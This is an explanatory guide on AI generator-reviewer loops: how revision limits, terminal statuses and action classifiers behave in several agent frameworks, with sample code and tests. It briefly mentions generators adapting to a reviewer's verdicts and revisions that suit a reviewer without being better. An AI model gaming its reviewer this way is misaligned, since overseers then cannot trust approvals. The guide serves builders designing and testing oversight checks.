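# What an AI pipeline should do when its reviewer still rejects the output after the last revision

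## How a review loop works and how it can end

In a review loop, an AI model called the *generator* produces a piece of work, and an automated judge called the *reviewer* checks it and sends it back for changes if it doesn't pass. The generator is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the work may be a letter, a report, a computer program or a mathematical proof. The reviewer can be a second language model, a smaller classifier or an ordinary program such as a set of software tests. The loop ends when the reviewer approves a draft or when the loop reaches the maximum number of rounds set by its builder. The builder has to decide what happens to work that the reviewer still rejects after the last round.

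Review loops are used in many kinds of work. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at the AI developer OpenAI whose coding agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) revise each proposed change until all the agent reviewers approve it. In mathematics, the research system in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) has a verifier that reads an assembled proof from beginning to end. If the verifier rejects the proof, the system revises the faulty parts and checks the proof again. Researchers who make training data also use loops as filters. The generator in *CUA-Gym* (2026) produces practice tasks for agents that operate computers, revising each task until five conditions hold or the rounds run out.

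### From first draft to approval

The loop starts from written criteria. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for a platform run by the AI developer Anthropic, shows a complete run. The generator had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars, covering seven topics. The reviewer worked from a longer document that turned each topic into checkable requirements. For instance, the brief had to give a figure for utilities' peak-demand charges. The reviewer also had to open every cited web page and look for the quoted words. It saw the brief and the criteria but none of the generator's reasoning.

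The first draft met five of the seven conditions. It described demand charges without a figure, and it took one company's net loss from a news article, although the criteria required the company's own filing with the US securities regulator. The reviewer rejected the draft and returned those two faults as feedback. The generator added the figure and cited a document from the regulator's website. A fresh reviewer read the whole revised brief and rejected it because the document was a press release the company had filed, rather than its annual or quarterly report. The generator then found the annual report, and the third review approved the brief. The loop stopped after about 13 minutes and three of its five permitted rounds. Both rejections depended on the wording of the criteria. The task given to the generator required only one named company's economics, and a reviewer who had only that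 task to check against would have accepted the news article.

Some loops require more than one approval. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that writes mathematics questions for the last year of school in Vietnam. Each question must pass three reviews in a row, and any failure resets the count to zero. One question asked where the tangent to a transformed cubic curve has a slope of −3. The reviewer solved the problem and found that the stated answer, 2, was wrong. The generator rewrote the question and gave 0.5, but the correct values were 4 and −4. The reviewer also rejected the next answer, −4 alone, because 4 was equally valid. The third correction required *x* to be negative, which left −4 as the only answer, and the question passed its three reviews.

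### Why a loop needs a limit

The basic procedure is not guaranteed to stop. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short code example, repeats until the reviewer returns "PASS" and has no other stopping condition. In the sample run, the generator must program a stack, a simple data structure, so that every operation takes constant time. The reviewer confirms that the first draft does this but sends it back for missing documentation and error handling. Its instructions allow approval only when it has no further suggestions, and a reviewer with that instruction can nearly always find another one.

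Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) warns of loops in which the reviewer keeps finding minor issues and the generator keeps adjusting, even though quality levelled off some rounds ago. Each round costs the operator money for model calls. It also takes time, so the guide advises against review loops where a user needs an immediate reply. A loop can also fail to converge because the generator cannot fix the fault. According to Nowicki and Bhat, a sign of this is a series of runs that all reach the limit with the same kind of complaint.

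Runaway loops seem to be uncommon, but they exist in working software. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops of any kind that lacked an effective limit. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, under 1% of those searched, though their tool detects only loops that are visible in the source code and missed at least seven more. Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up charges for model use. One program asked a model for a plan, discarded any plan that it could not read or that failed a check, and asked again, with no limit on attempts.

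A *revision budget* is the maximum number of revisions allowed before the loop must stop. When the budget runs out without the reviewer's approval, the draft may be nearly right or no better than the first, so a program shouldn't assume the work is good just because the loop has finished. Well-designed software therefore records why the loop ended in a machine-readable *terminal status*. Anthropic's platform documentation *Define outcomes*, for example, lists "satisfied" and "max_iterations_reached" as separate results.

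Builders also need to make sure that the reviewer checks the last revision before the loop ends. An *unresolved item* is an output that the reviewer still rejects when the revision budget is used up, and that definition assumes that the reviewer has read the last revision. In Nguyen and colleagues' published pseudocode, with a limit of three corrections, the loop ends as soon as the generator makes the third one and returns the question as rejected without checking its final version. In their own trace of the cubic-curve question, the third correction passes review, but the pseudocode as written would have discarded the question.

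### Three exits for unresolved work

To *ship* an unresolved item is to release it to its user or to the next stage of the pipeline without the reviewer's approval. For example, an office program ships a meeting summary if it emails the last draft to everyone who attended while the reviewer's complaint is still unanswered. Researchers sometimes build shipping into an experiment. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a model solve olympiad mathematics problems and let it revise a rejected answer once. The revised answer counted as final, with no second review.

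To *escalate* is to pass the item to a person, who decides. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends this when an agent exceeds a set number of retries. For example, a customer-service system transfers the conversation to a member of staff if it still cannot work out what the customer wants after several attempts.

To *withhold* is to release no output and report that none was approved. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) did this when generating sample answers in two phases, each capped at five rounds. It discarded every sample that reached the cap without passing, which was fewer than 3% in the first phase and about 8% in the second. This did little harm because nobody was waiting for any particular sample. Withholding matters more in a product with customers. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the writing tool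 Spiral returns only drafts that meet its editorial standard, so a customer would receive nothing if every draft fell short.

### Finished products and proposed actions

Some reviewers judge an agent's action, such as deleting files or sending data to an outside server, before the agent carries it out. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions by coding agents to illustrate how such a reviewer works at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. The agent continues by a safer route after four of the denials, and stops and asks the user after the other three.

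A denied action changes nothing, so the agent can try something else. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) describes a program that makes web pages more accessible and undoes any edit that fails its checks. When the researchers gave it 126 harmful edits, it rejected all of them and left every page byte-for-byte identical to the original. Cursor, which makes a code editor, designed its reviewer to explain each block so that the agent can often find a safer approach without interrupting anyone. If the agent cannot make progress, a person can take over. This happens in Anthropic's coding tool after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

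Rejecting a finished product has a different effect from blocking an action. If a company withholds a letter, it avoids sending a faulty one, but the customer who asked about a refund still has no answer. The more the customer needs the reply, the more harm this does. A builder who applies an action reviewer's rule, "when in doubt, block", to letters or reports has to account for that harm. The distinction between products and actions is blurred in places, since sending a letter is also an action and a blocked agent may leave its whole task undone, so the practical test is whether somebody is waiting for what the reviewer stopped.

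### False rejection and false acceptance

A reviewer makes a *false rejection* when it rejects an output that is good enough, and a *false acceptance* when it approves one that is not. Tanveer measured both on 100 problems, of which the generator had solved 52 correctly at the first attempt. A reviewer from a different family of models rejected 27 of the 48 wrong answers (56%) and one of the 52 right ones (2%). The generator's own model, used as the reviewer, rejected 41 of the wrong answers (85%) but also 18 of the right ones (35%). The rejection rates for the reviewer from the other family might have been somewhat higher if Tanveer had not counted its empty or unreadable reviews, 16% of the total, as approvals. The experiment used one generator and only problems with numerical answers, so the percentages will not apply to letters or code.

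Builders can often reduce missed faults by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found that they could instruct OpenAI's code reviewer to report only the most certain and serious faults, as many faults as possible, or anything in between. When it reported more, it caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. For checks during a model's training, they accept an over-sensitive reviewer because a missed fault does more harm there than a false alarm. For the reviewer that programmers see, they accepted more missed bugs to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that people stop using a tool that raises too many.

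False acceptances are harder to notice, because approved work leaves the loop and nobody looks at it again unless a user complains. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, the reviewer approved questions for 47 of 50 requests in each of two runs, but mathematics teachers who did not know where the questions came from judged at most 56.8% of them ready for use. The teachers may have applied a stricter standard than the reviewer's criteria, which would explain some of the gap, but they also found invalid statements and incomplete solutions that the reviewer was supposed to catch. Repeated rounds may widen such gaps, because a reviewer that is reliable on isolated drafts can accumulate false acceptances once the generator adapts to its verdicts (*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, 2026).

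### A thousand letters a day

Suppose a company uses a generator to write letters to its customers and a reviewer to check them for accuracy, tone and company policy. Each day 1,000 letters reach their last review and can't be revised again. 900 are good enough to send. The other 100 are bad, for example because they promise a refund the company will not pay or give the wrong date for an appointment. The reviewer rejects 80% of the bad letters and 5% of the good ones. These invented numbers give the following results for one day.

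| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good letters | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad letters | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The company has 125 unresolved letters a day. The reviewer wrongly rejects only one good letter in twenty, but good letters are so much more common than bad ones that 45 of the 125 (36%) are good. The reviewer also approves 20 bad letters, which go out because rules about unresolved items don't apply to them. The company can ship, escalate or withhold the 125 unresolved letters, but the verdict alone does not show whether a letter is one of the 80 bad ones or the 45 good ones.

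## Check what the software does when the limit is reached

Before the company decides what to do with its 125 unresolved letters, it should find out what its software already does with them. Many builders use an *agent framework*, a library or hosted service that calls the models, passes messages between them and stops the run at some limit. A builder who doesn't check what happens at that limit gets the framework's default behavior. Some frameworks leave the last draft where the next program can pick it up, while others raise an error, which interrupts the program and returns no draft.

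The builder needs to know each framework's default limit and what it counts, because a limit of 25 can mean 25 reviews, 25 model calls or something else. The builder also needs to know whether the framework still returns an output when it reaches the limit, what error or status it reports, and whether it brings in a person.

### A status and a file to download

Anthropic's hosted platform, Claude Managed Agents, has a built-in review loop. The loop runs for three iterations by default, and the builder can set a limit of up to 20. After each review, the platform sends the builder's program a result. One result means the output was approved, and another means the loop reached its limit. Anthropic also lists "interrupted", "failed" and "needs_revision", which starts another round.

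The platform returns "failed" when the criteria do not fit the work at all, for example because they contradict the task description. A draft that the reviewer rejects in every round ends with "max_iterations_reached" instead, so a program that holds back work only when the result is "failed" will let rejected drafts through.

The agent saves its files in an output folder, and the builder's program downloads them from there. The download works the same way whatever the result was, and Anthropic's sample code fetches the first file without checking the result. The platform leaves the session idle with its history intact, so the builder can continue it as an ordinary conversation or give the agent a new goal. The platform doesn't call in a person, but a company could add escalation by having an employee open the idle session and tell the agent what to fix.

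Anthropic has changed its description of what happens between the last review and the idle state. The July 2026 Japanese edition of *アウトカムを定義する* ("Define outcomes") allowed the agent one last revision after the limit, with no further evaluation. A builder who downloaded the file might therefore have received a different version from the one the reviewer rejected, and the reviewer's explanation might not have matched it. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation instead describes "one final acknowledgment turn", again with no further evaluation.

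The new wording suggests that the agent only reports that it has stopped. It doesn't rule out file changes during that turn, and the software itself may not have changed. Builders can check the platform's event log, which records the agent's messages and tool use. If the agent writes to a file after the last evaluation ends, nobody has reviewed the version that the builder downloads.

### Errors at a step limit

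LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents a workflow as a graph. Each node does one job, and the connections between nodes determine what runs next. A simple review loop has a node that writes, a node that reviews and a connection back to the writer. LangGraph limits the number of *super-steps*, which are rounds in which one or more nodes run. According to LangChain, the JavaScript version allows 25 super-steps by default and raises an error called GraphRecursionError if a run exceeds the limit. The Python version raises an error of the same name when a run uses up its steps, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*.

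Super-steps are hard to relate to quantities a builder cares about, such as model calls and tool calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* on LangChain's forum, nirgi described a successful run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, worked out from the source code that the run had used only about 33 to 35 super-steps, because simultaneous tool calls count as one. In a review loop where each draft and each review takes one super-step, the default limit of 25 would allow about twelve rounds. The limit could also stop the loop after a draft is written but before it is reviewed.

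When the limit stops the run, the caller gets the error and no draft. In the reply to nirgi, pawel-twardziak gives two ways to keep the work. The program can receive a copy of the state after every super-step and keep the latest one. Or it can save the state as it runs, read it back after the error and resume the run with a higher limit.

Resuming helps only if more rounds would solve the problem. LangChain's troubleshooting page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* advises builders to look for an accidental infinite loop and, if the graph is merely complex, to raise the limit, which its example sets to 1,000. If the reviewer will never approve the letter, raising the limit to 1,000 only leads to more rejected letters at greater cost. It is better to treat the step limit as protection against bugs and to set the revision budget separately. pawel-twardziak recommends something similar for agents in general.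 The example allows 15 model calls and sets a step limit of 200, which only a runaway program should reach.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, counts turns. In each turn, it calls the model and then runs any tools the model requested. The default limit in version 0.6.0 is ten turns, according to Tessl, which publishes a copy of the toolkit's interface. OpenAI's *Running agents* says that a run that goes over its limit raises an error called MaxTurnsExceeded. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reported being unable to retrieve the final output or the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have finished some of the work. The user caught the error and tried one more round, which raised the same error.

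The toolkit also lets builders replace the error with a prepared answer. In OpenAI's example, the program returns "I couldn't finish within the turn limit" and asks for a narrower request. That works well in a chat, where a person reads the message and responds. In the letter pipeline, however, the message arrives in the same field as a finished letter, so a mailing program that reads only that field would send the message to the customer.

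If the builder runs the generator and the reviewer separately, each run has its own turn limit, and the builder's code, not the turn limit, sets the number of reviews. The toolkit also has a built-in reviewer, called an output guardrail, which checks an agent's final response before delivery. If the guardrail rejects the response, the toolkit raises an error. To have the generator revise the response, the builder's code must catch that error and start another run.

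An error at least makes it hard to mistake rejected work for approved work, especially if it has a specific name. The data platform Narrative records "AgentLoopMaxIterationsExceeded" on any run that reaches its cap, so a monitoring program can count these cases separately from network failures. But if the program doesn't save the draft when it raises the error, all 125 letters are withheld, including the 45 good ones, and an employee has nothing to correct. If the program handles letters one after another and doesn't catch the error, the letters still in the queue may not go out either. And if a scheduler automatically reruns failed jobs, each error starts a new loop with a fresh budget, so the limit no longer caps the total cost.

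### A person in every round

Agno, another agent framework, can pause a loop after each iteration for a person to review the output. In Agno's *Loop Iteration Review Example*, an agent shortens and polishes a text. If the person accepts the result, the loop stops and keeps it. If the person rejects it, with or without comments, the agent receives its previous version and tries again.

Having a person review every round doesn't determine what happens at the limit. The example allows five iterations and treats a rejection as "try another iteration", but it doesn't specify what happens after a fifth rejection. Its last lines print the run's final status and output in every case. A builder who adapts the example should reject all five versions and check the printed status and output. If the program returns the fifth version as its final output, the person's last rejection has had no effect on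 what the next stage receives.

### How Claude Code handles repeated blocks

In the *auto mode* of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the reviewer is a second model called the classifier, which decides whether an action may run. Claude can read files and edit most files in the project folder without this check. Most other actions, including many system commands and network requests, go to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deleting cloud files in bulk or running code straight from the internet.

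After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode pauses until the user approves the blocked action. Anthropic says users cannot change either threshold. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* specified in September 2026 that any allowed action resets the consecutive count to zero, while the total lasts through the session and resets only when it triggers a pause itself.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) explains why auto mode doesn't end the session the first time its classifier blocks an action. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Ending the session at every block would ruin long tasks, whereas a mistaken block usually means one retry if the session continues.

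At that error rate, a session would reach twenty mistaken blocks only after about 5,000 harmless actions. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely rare if the mistakes were independent, so a streak of three probably has a single cause. The agent may be trying to do something the user would not want. More often, according to Anthropic, the classifier is missing context about the user's systems. For example, an agent that needs to upload files to a company server will be blocked on every attempt until a person tells the classifier that the server belongs to the company, which is a quick fix.

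The pause is useful only if somebody is there to respond and looks carefully. In an experiment by Anthropic, most testers approved a dangerous command. Claude Code can also run from a script with nobody at the keyboard. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended the process when an unattended run reached either threshold. According to the September and November documentation, Claude Code instead blocks the action and lets Claude keep working, unless the builder has supplied a tool to handle permission requests.

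Carrying on lets Claude finish the rest of the work, but an unattended run can now end with an essential step missing. Suppose a nightly script asks Claude to update a price list and upload it, and the classifier blocks every upload attempt. Claude may finish the update and end the run while customers still see the old prices. The script should check that the new list is online before it reports success. Builders can also log the blocks with a *hook*, a small program that Claude Code runs when a particular event occurs. Anthropic provides a hook for denied actions that receives the exact command.

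A builder also has to know which mode an unattended run uses. In recent versions, Claude Code starts these runs in manual mode unless the builder chooses another. It then denies any action that needs approval, unless a rule or a program supplied by the builder approves it. A script that worked with someone at the keyboard may therefore do less when it runs unattended, even if the classifier blocks nothing.

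When the classifier reaches no decision, for example because its response is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action and may omit the block from the user's list of recent denials. If Anthropic's servers run the check and return no decision for ten responses in a row, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn.

Claude Code treats finished work differently from actions. An agent can hand part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent, and the classifier reviews the subagent's work before the first agent reads the subagent's report. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. Discarding the report would not undo what the subagent had already done, and the first agent may need the information to repair any damage.

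### The defaults side by side

The table gives each product's behaviour when the builder changes nothing. The limits are not comparable with one another because they count different things.

| Software | Limit | Does an output come back? | Error or status | Is a person called? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | 3 iterations by default, 20 at most | Yes, the files remain available | "max_iterations_reached" | No |
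| LangGraph (JavaScript) | 25 super-steps by default | No, unless the program has streamed or saved the state | GraphRecursionError | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns by default in version 0.6.0 | No, unless the builder supplies a prepared answer | MaxTurnsExceeded | No |
| Agno's review example | 5 iterations, set in the example | Not specified after a fifth rejection | The program prints a final status | Yes, after every iteration |
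| Claude Code auto mode, user present | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | The blocked action does not run | Auto mode pauses | Yes |
| Claude Code auto mode, unattended | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | The blocked action does not run, but the run continues | The run does not stop | No |

Only the products that already involve a person bring one in when the limit is reached. The builder of a pipeline that runs on its own has to write the escalation step.

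### Two faults in hand-written loops

Builders who write their own loop can easily introduce two faults. The 2024 sample code from Anthropic, which has no limit, can return only a draft that the reviewer has approved. The obvious way to add a limit is to repeat the loop three times and return whatever draft is left:

```
draft = generate(task)
repeat 3 times:
    review = check(draft)
    if review.approved:
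        return draft
    draft = revise(draft, review.complaints)
return draft
```

Suppose the reviewer rejects the original draft of a letter and the first two revisions. The generator makes a third revision, the loop ends, and the program returns that revision without review. The letter may be fine, or the generator may have corrected the appointment date but added a refund that the company won't pay. The pseudocode by Nguyen and colleagues also skips the last review, but it discards the question, so nobody receives unchecked work.

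This *unreviewed last revision* causes trouble even if the company passes the letter to an employee. The employee gets the third revision, but the reviewer's latest complaints are about the second, so the employee may look for a mistake that is no longer there and miss a new one.

A builder who notices the problem might simply leave out the last revision:

```
draft = generate(task)
for round in 1, 2, 3:
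    review = check(draft)
    if review.approved:
        return draft
    if round < 3:
        draft = revise(draft, review.complaints)
return draft
```

The reviewer has now read every draft, but this version has a *missing terminal status*. The program returns rejected letters in the same form as approved ones, so the mailing program sends all 1,000. Customers receive 100 bad letters a day instead of 20, as many as they would with no reviewer.

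Published advice can lead to the same fault. One code sample that pawel-twardziak wrote for nirgi catches LangGraph's error, logs a warning and returns the last saved state. The log may help a developer later, but the next stage of a pipeline doesn't read it. The returned state lacks the structured answer that a completed run would contain, so a program could detect the difference by checking for that answer. Another sample stops an agent after 30 seconds and adds a message about the deadline. Later programs still receive what looks like a completed run, which the sample presents as an advantage but which would be a serious problem for a rejected letter.

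The loop below avoids both faults. It allows three revisions and up to four reviews:

```
draft = generate(task)
revisions = 0
repeat:
    review = check(draft)
    if review.approved:
        return draft, status "approved"
    if revisions == 3:
        return draft, status "limit_reached", review.complaints
    draft = revise(draft, review.complaints)
    revisions = revisions + 1
```

The program checks the limit after the review and before the next revision, so the reviewer has always read the draft it returns. It returns the letter with the reviewer's complaints about that draft, and the company can still send, escalate or withhold the letter.

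The status has to stay with the letter through every later stage. The mailing program should send a letter automatically only if the status is exactly "approved". If it sends everything except letters marked "failed", it will also send those marked "limit_reached" and any whose status is missing. A company that decides to send some unresolved letters should add a separate rule for them, so that its records still show which letters the reviewer approved.

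### Make the reviewer reject everything

A builder can test all of this by replacing the reviewer with a few lines of code that reject every draft. The test should run the whole pipeline, including the stage that sends the letters, but the letters should go to a test mailbox instead of real customers. The generator should number its drafts, and the fake reviewer should include the draft's number in each complaint.

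With a budget of three revisions, a correct loop produces drafts 0 to 3 and four reviews. It returns draft 3 with the reviewer's complaint about draft 3 and the status "limit_reached". If the loop returns draft 3 with a complaint about draft 2, the reviewer never checked the last revision. If the letter reaches the test mailbox although the company meant to withhold it, a later stage either didn't receive the status or didn't act on it. If the company meant to escalate the letter, the builder should confirm that the draft reaches an employee's queue. The builder should then repeat the test with a reviewer that returns unreadable text and one that never answers, because different code may handle those cases.

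Hosted products need a different test, since the builder can't always replace the reviewer. On Claude Managed Agents, the builder can set the limit to one iteration and add a criterion that the first draft is almost certain to miss. The criterion must not contradict the task, because the platform would then return "failed" and the test wouldn't show what happens when the limit is reached. For Claude Code, the builder can add a temporary rule that makes the classifier block a harmless command, and then run a script that needs that command. Anthropic warns that a custom list replaces the built-in rules unless it includes the entry "$defaults", so a test that omits it could switch off the protection against data leaks.

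The builder should repeat the test after each upgrade. Between March and September 2026, Anthropic's documented behaviour for unattended runs changed from ending the process to continuing it. A script that relied on the process ending to raise an alarm would no longer raise one.

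## Set the number of revisions and notice when a loop is stuck

A loop can handle its revision limit correctly and still have a limit that is too low or too high. If the letter company stops after three revisions, it might miss some of its 125 unresolved letters that would have passed after a fourth, but if it allows ten, it may pay for seven more versions of a letter that will never pass. In published experiments, the value of another revision varies widely between models and kinds of work. A builder can take a starting limit from those experiments but needs the pipeline's own records to choose the final one.

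### Revision without new information

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues published *Self-Refine*, a method in which one model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, with no extra training. According to Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, it improved the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as writing code, solving mathematics problems and inventing acronyms. Results on reasoning soon looked less encouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) is one of several studies in which models often failed to correct themselves without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse, as Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*

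Tao and colleagues asked five models and a group of non-expert annotators to answer questions, then showed them each question again with their own answer. They could keep or change the answer, but weren't told whether it was right. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, the annotators' average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. The models' accuracy barely changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82.9% to 81.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. In another task, models and annotators guessed the score, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review. All five models did worse on the second attempt, while the annotators improved. The five models are old by now, but two from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern.

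Tao and colleagues argue that a model's first answer contains no information about the truth that wasn't already in the question, so rereading it can't reduce the model's uncertainty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators had no new information either. A second pass also gives the model more time to think, which matters if it ran out on the first attempt. Huang and Yang (2025) report in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its reasoning allowance on its first attempt at an olympiad problem. When they asked it to review and improve its work, the solutions got noticeably better, although they didn't measure by how much.

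A reviewer is more useful if it can check something the generator did not. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the reviewer tests an agent's claims while the agent works and returns counterexamples. On one optimisation problem, an agent with the reviewer and one without first reached the same wrong value. The reviewer showed by calculation that the value was wrong, and the agent working with it corrected the value. Agents with the reviewer did better in all three domains tested. In two of them, the system sent an agent back at most three times for each final answer.

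### Eight rounds of exact feedback

Good feedback doesn't guarantee a repair. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models can persist with a wrong answer even after a critique from a source that knows the right one, according to Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. A critique can still be vague or leave something out, so Jiang and colleagues designed an experiment in which the feedback was always correct and complete. Their reviewers were ordinary programs that listed every remaining fault after each draft. They gave 19 models up to eight revisions on three kinds of writing task, with 480 tasks of each kind:

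- *Exact length*: write a text with exactly the requested number of words, between 10 and 500, that contains certain words or phrases.
- *Lexical*: use particular words, in some tasks at particular positions or at the ends of sentences.
- *Compositional*: write a set number of sentences while avoiding forbidden words or keeping each sentence within a length range.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the models had completed after a given number of revisions.

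| Task | Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Exact length | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 41.1 | 70.1 |
| Exact length | Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Lexical | GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.9 | 91.3 | 97.3 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Lexical | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.8 | 50.2 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
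| Lexical | Qwen3 14B | 28.3 | 35.2 | 39.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Compositional | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Compositional | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1 | 90.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| Compositional | Qwen3 14B | 40.6 | 48.8 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 70.6 |

No single revision limit suits all nine rows. Between the fourth revision and the eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 29 points on exact-length tasks but only one point on lexical tasks. With a limit of two, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed 37% of the exact-length tasks, though it could do nearly all of them with more revisions.

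Averaged over the three kinds of task, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Model size was a poor guide to success, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% and Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0%. Some models hardly responded to the feedback. In a separate test of single revisions, Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for changes ranging from ten words fewer to twenty words more, and its median change in length was zero.

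The experiment is a limited guide to letters or reports, because a program can count words but can't determine whether an apology sounds sincere, and a real reviewer makes mistakes. The strongest models also failed too rarely to show much about how they fail (GPT-5.6 Sol missed about three of its 1,440 tasks), so the failure patterns described below come mostly from weaker models.

### What a stuck loop looks like

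In most failed runs, the model resubmitted an exact copy of an earlier draft. Jiang and colleagues found such repeats in 84.8% of the failures on exact length, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional ones. Many of these models had stopped changing the text. The last three drafts were identical in 55% of exact-length failures, 49% of lexical failures and 71% of compositional ones. Some other runs cycled through two, three or four versions.

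Runs with more repeated drafts were also less likely to succeed in the remaining rounds. Jiang and colleagues examined 6,274 exact-length runs that were still failing after the fourth revision, adjusting for the model, the size of the remaining error and several other differences. The odds ratio was 0.047, which means that if a run with no repeats had a 50% chance of later success, a similar run with all repeats would have a chance of about 4.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.017 to 0.130, so the exact size is uncertain, but the association is strong. It doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, because a task that is too hard for the model could produce both.

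Extra revisions rarely turned a failed run into a success. Jiang and colleagues selected 144 runs that had failed after eight revisions, 24 from each of six models, and let them continue up to a total of 32. Twelve succeeded and 113 did not. The other 19 stopped early because the conversation had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Ten of the twelve successes came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose success rate on exact length was still rising at the eighth revision. The other five models had two successes in 120 runs, although most of the Gemma 2 9B runs filled the context window before reaching 32 revisions. So before raising a limit, a builder should check whether items are still passing in the last round or two.

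### Work out what one more round is worth

The most useful number in the logs is each round's *rescue rate*, meaning the share of items entering the round that the reviewer approves at its end. The overall pass rate can hide this number because every round adds its successes to an already large total.

*PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) paired a model that offers mental-health support with a reviewer that used a clinical rating scale, and tested the pair in simulated conversations. Without revision, 69.0% of conversations met the paper's quality threshold. This rose to 77.3%, 83.9%, 86.7% and 87.8% with limits of one, two, three and four revisions. The first revision brought only 8.2 of the 18.8 points gained, although the paper concludes that a single revision captures most of the benefit. Of the conversations still below the threshold, the first revision rescued 27%, the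 second 29%, the third 17% and the fourth 9%, so the second worked as well as the first. These figures favour a limit of two or three. Since the same kind of reviewer guided the revisions and scored the conversations, part of the gain may come from replies that suit the reviewer without being better.

Suppose the letter company's log shows that the reviewer approved 600 of 1,000 first drafts in one day, and that each further round of one revision and one review costs 5 cents. The cost per extra approval is the cost of a round divided by its rescue rate.

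| Round | Letters entering | Newly approved | Rescue rate | Cost per extra approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First revision | 400 | 200 | 50% | 10 cents |
| Second revision | 200 | 60 | 30% | 17 cents |
| Third revision | 140 | 15 | 11% | 47 cents |

That leaves 125 letters still rejected. If the rescue rate fell to 4% in a fourth round, the company would gain five approvals at $1.25 each. That could still be cheaper than five minutes of an employee's time, so the cost of the model alone may not be a reason to stop. But the company should have somebody read a sample of the late approvals, because the reviewer may pass a letter on its fourth review even if it hasn't improved.

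If the program has saved every draft and verdict, the builder can test a lower limit by using the log to count how many runs would have passed with one revision or two. Jiang and colleagues did this for every limit from zero to eight. The log has no data beyond the current limit, so to test a higher one, the company can run a random sample of unresolved letters for several more rounds without sending any of them.

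The builder should also check what share of the pipeline's resources goes to failed runs. In *SWE-Effi*, Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents on 50 real software problems. The SWE-agent program running GPT-4o-mini solved 10% of them, and its average failed attempt used more than four times the resources of a successful one, so failures took over 97% of the total. Newer models fail less often on such problems, but wherever successes finish early and failures run to the limit, stopping hopeless runs sooner saves more than speeding up successful ones.

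Until a company has its own figures, three revisions is a sensible starting limit for written work. Several systems in this section use three, and Anthropic's hosted platform defaults to it, but this is more a convention than a finding. It may be worth allowing more rounds for a task with an exact target, such as a word count, if the model is still getting closer.

### Stop early when nothing changes

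A fixed limit allows a stalled letter as many revisions as one that is still improving. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, built a loop for telescope proposals that can stop before its limit of three rounds. It stops early only if, after a round, the new draft is nearly the same as the last and the reviewer's score has changed by less than one point. Drafts count as nearly the same if their cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two texts are, with 1 for a perfect match) is above 0.90. The loop requires both conditions because chance variation could produce either one alone. Wang and colleagues had seen generators respond to criticism with trivial edits and reviewers then repeat much the same comments.

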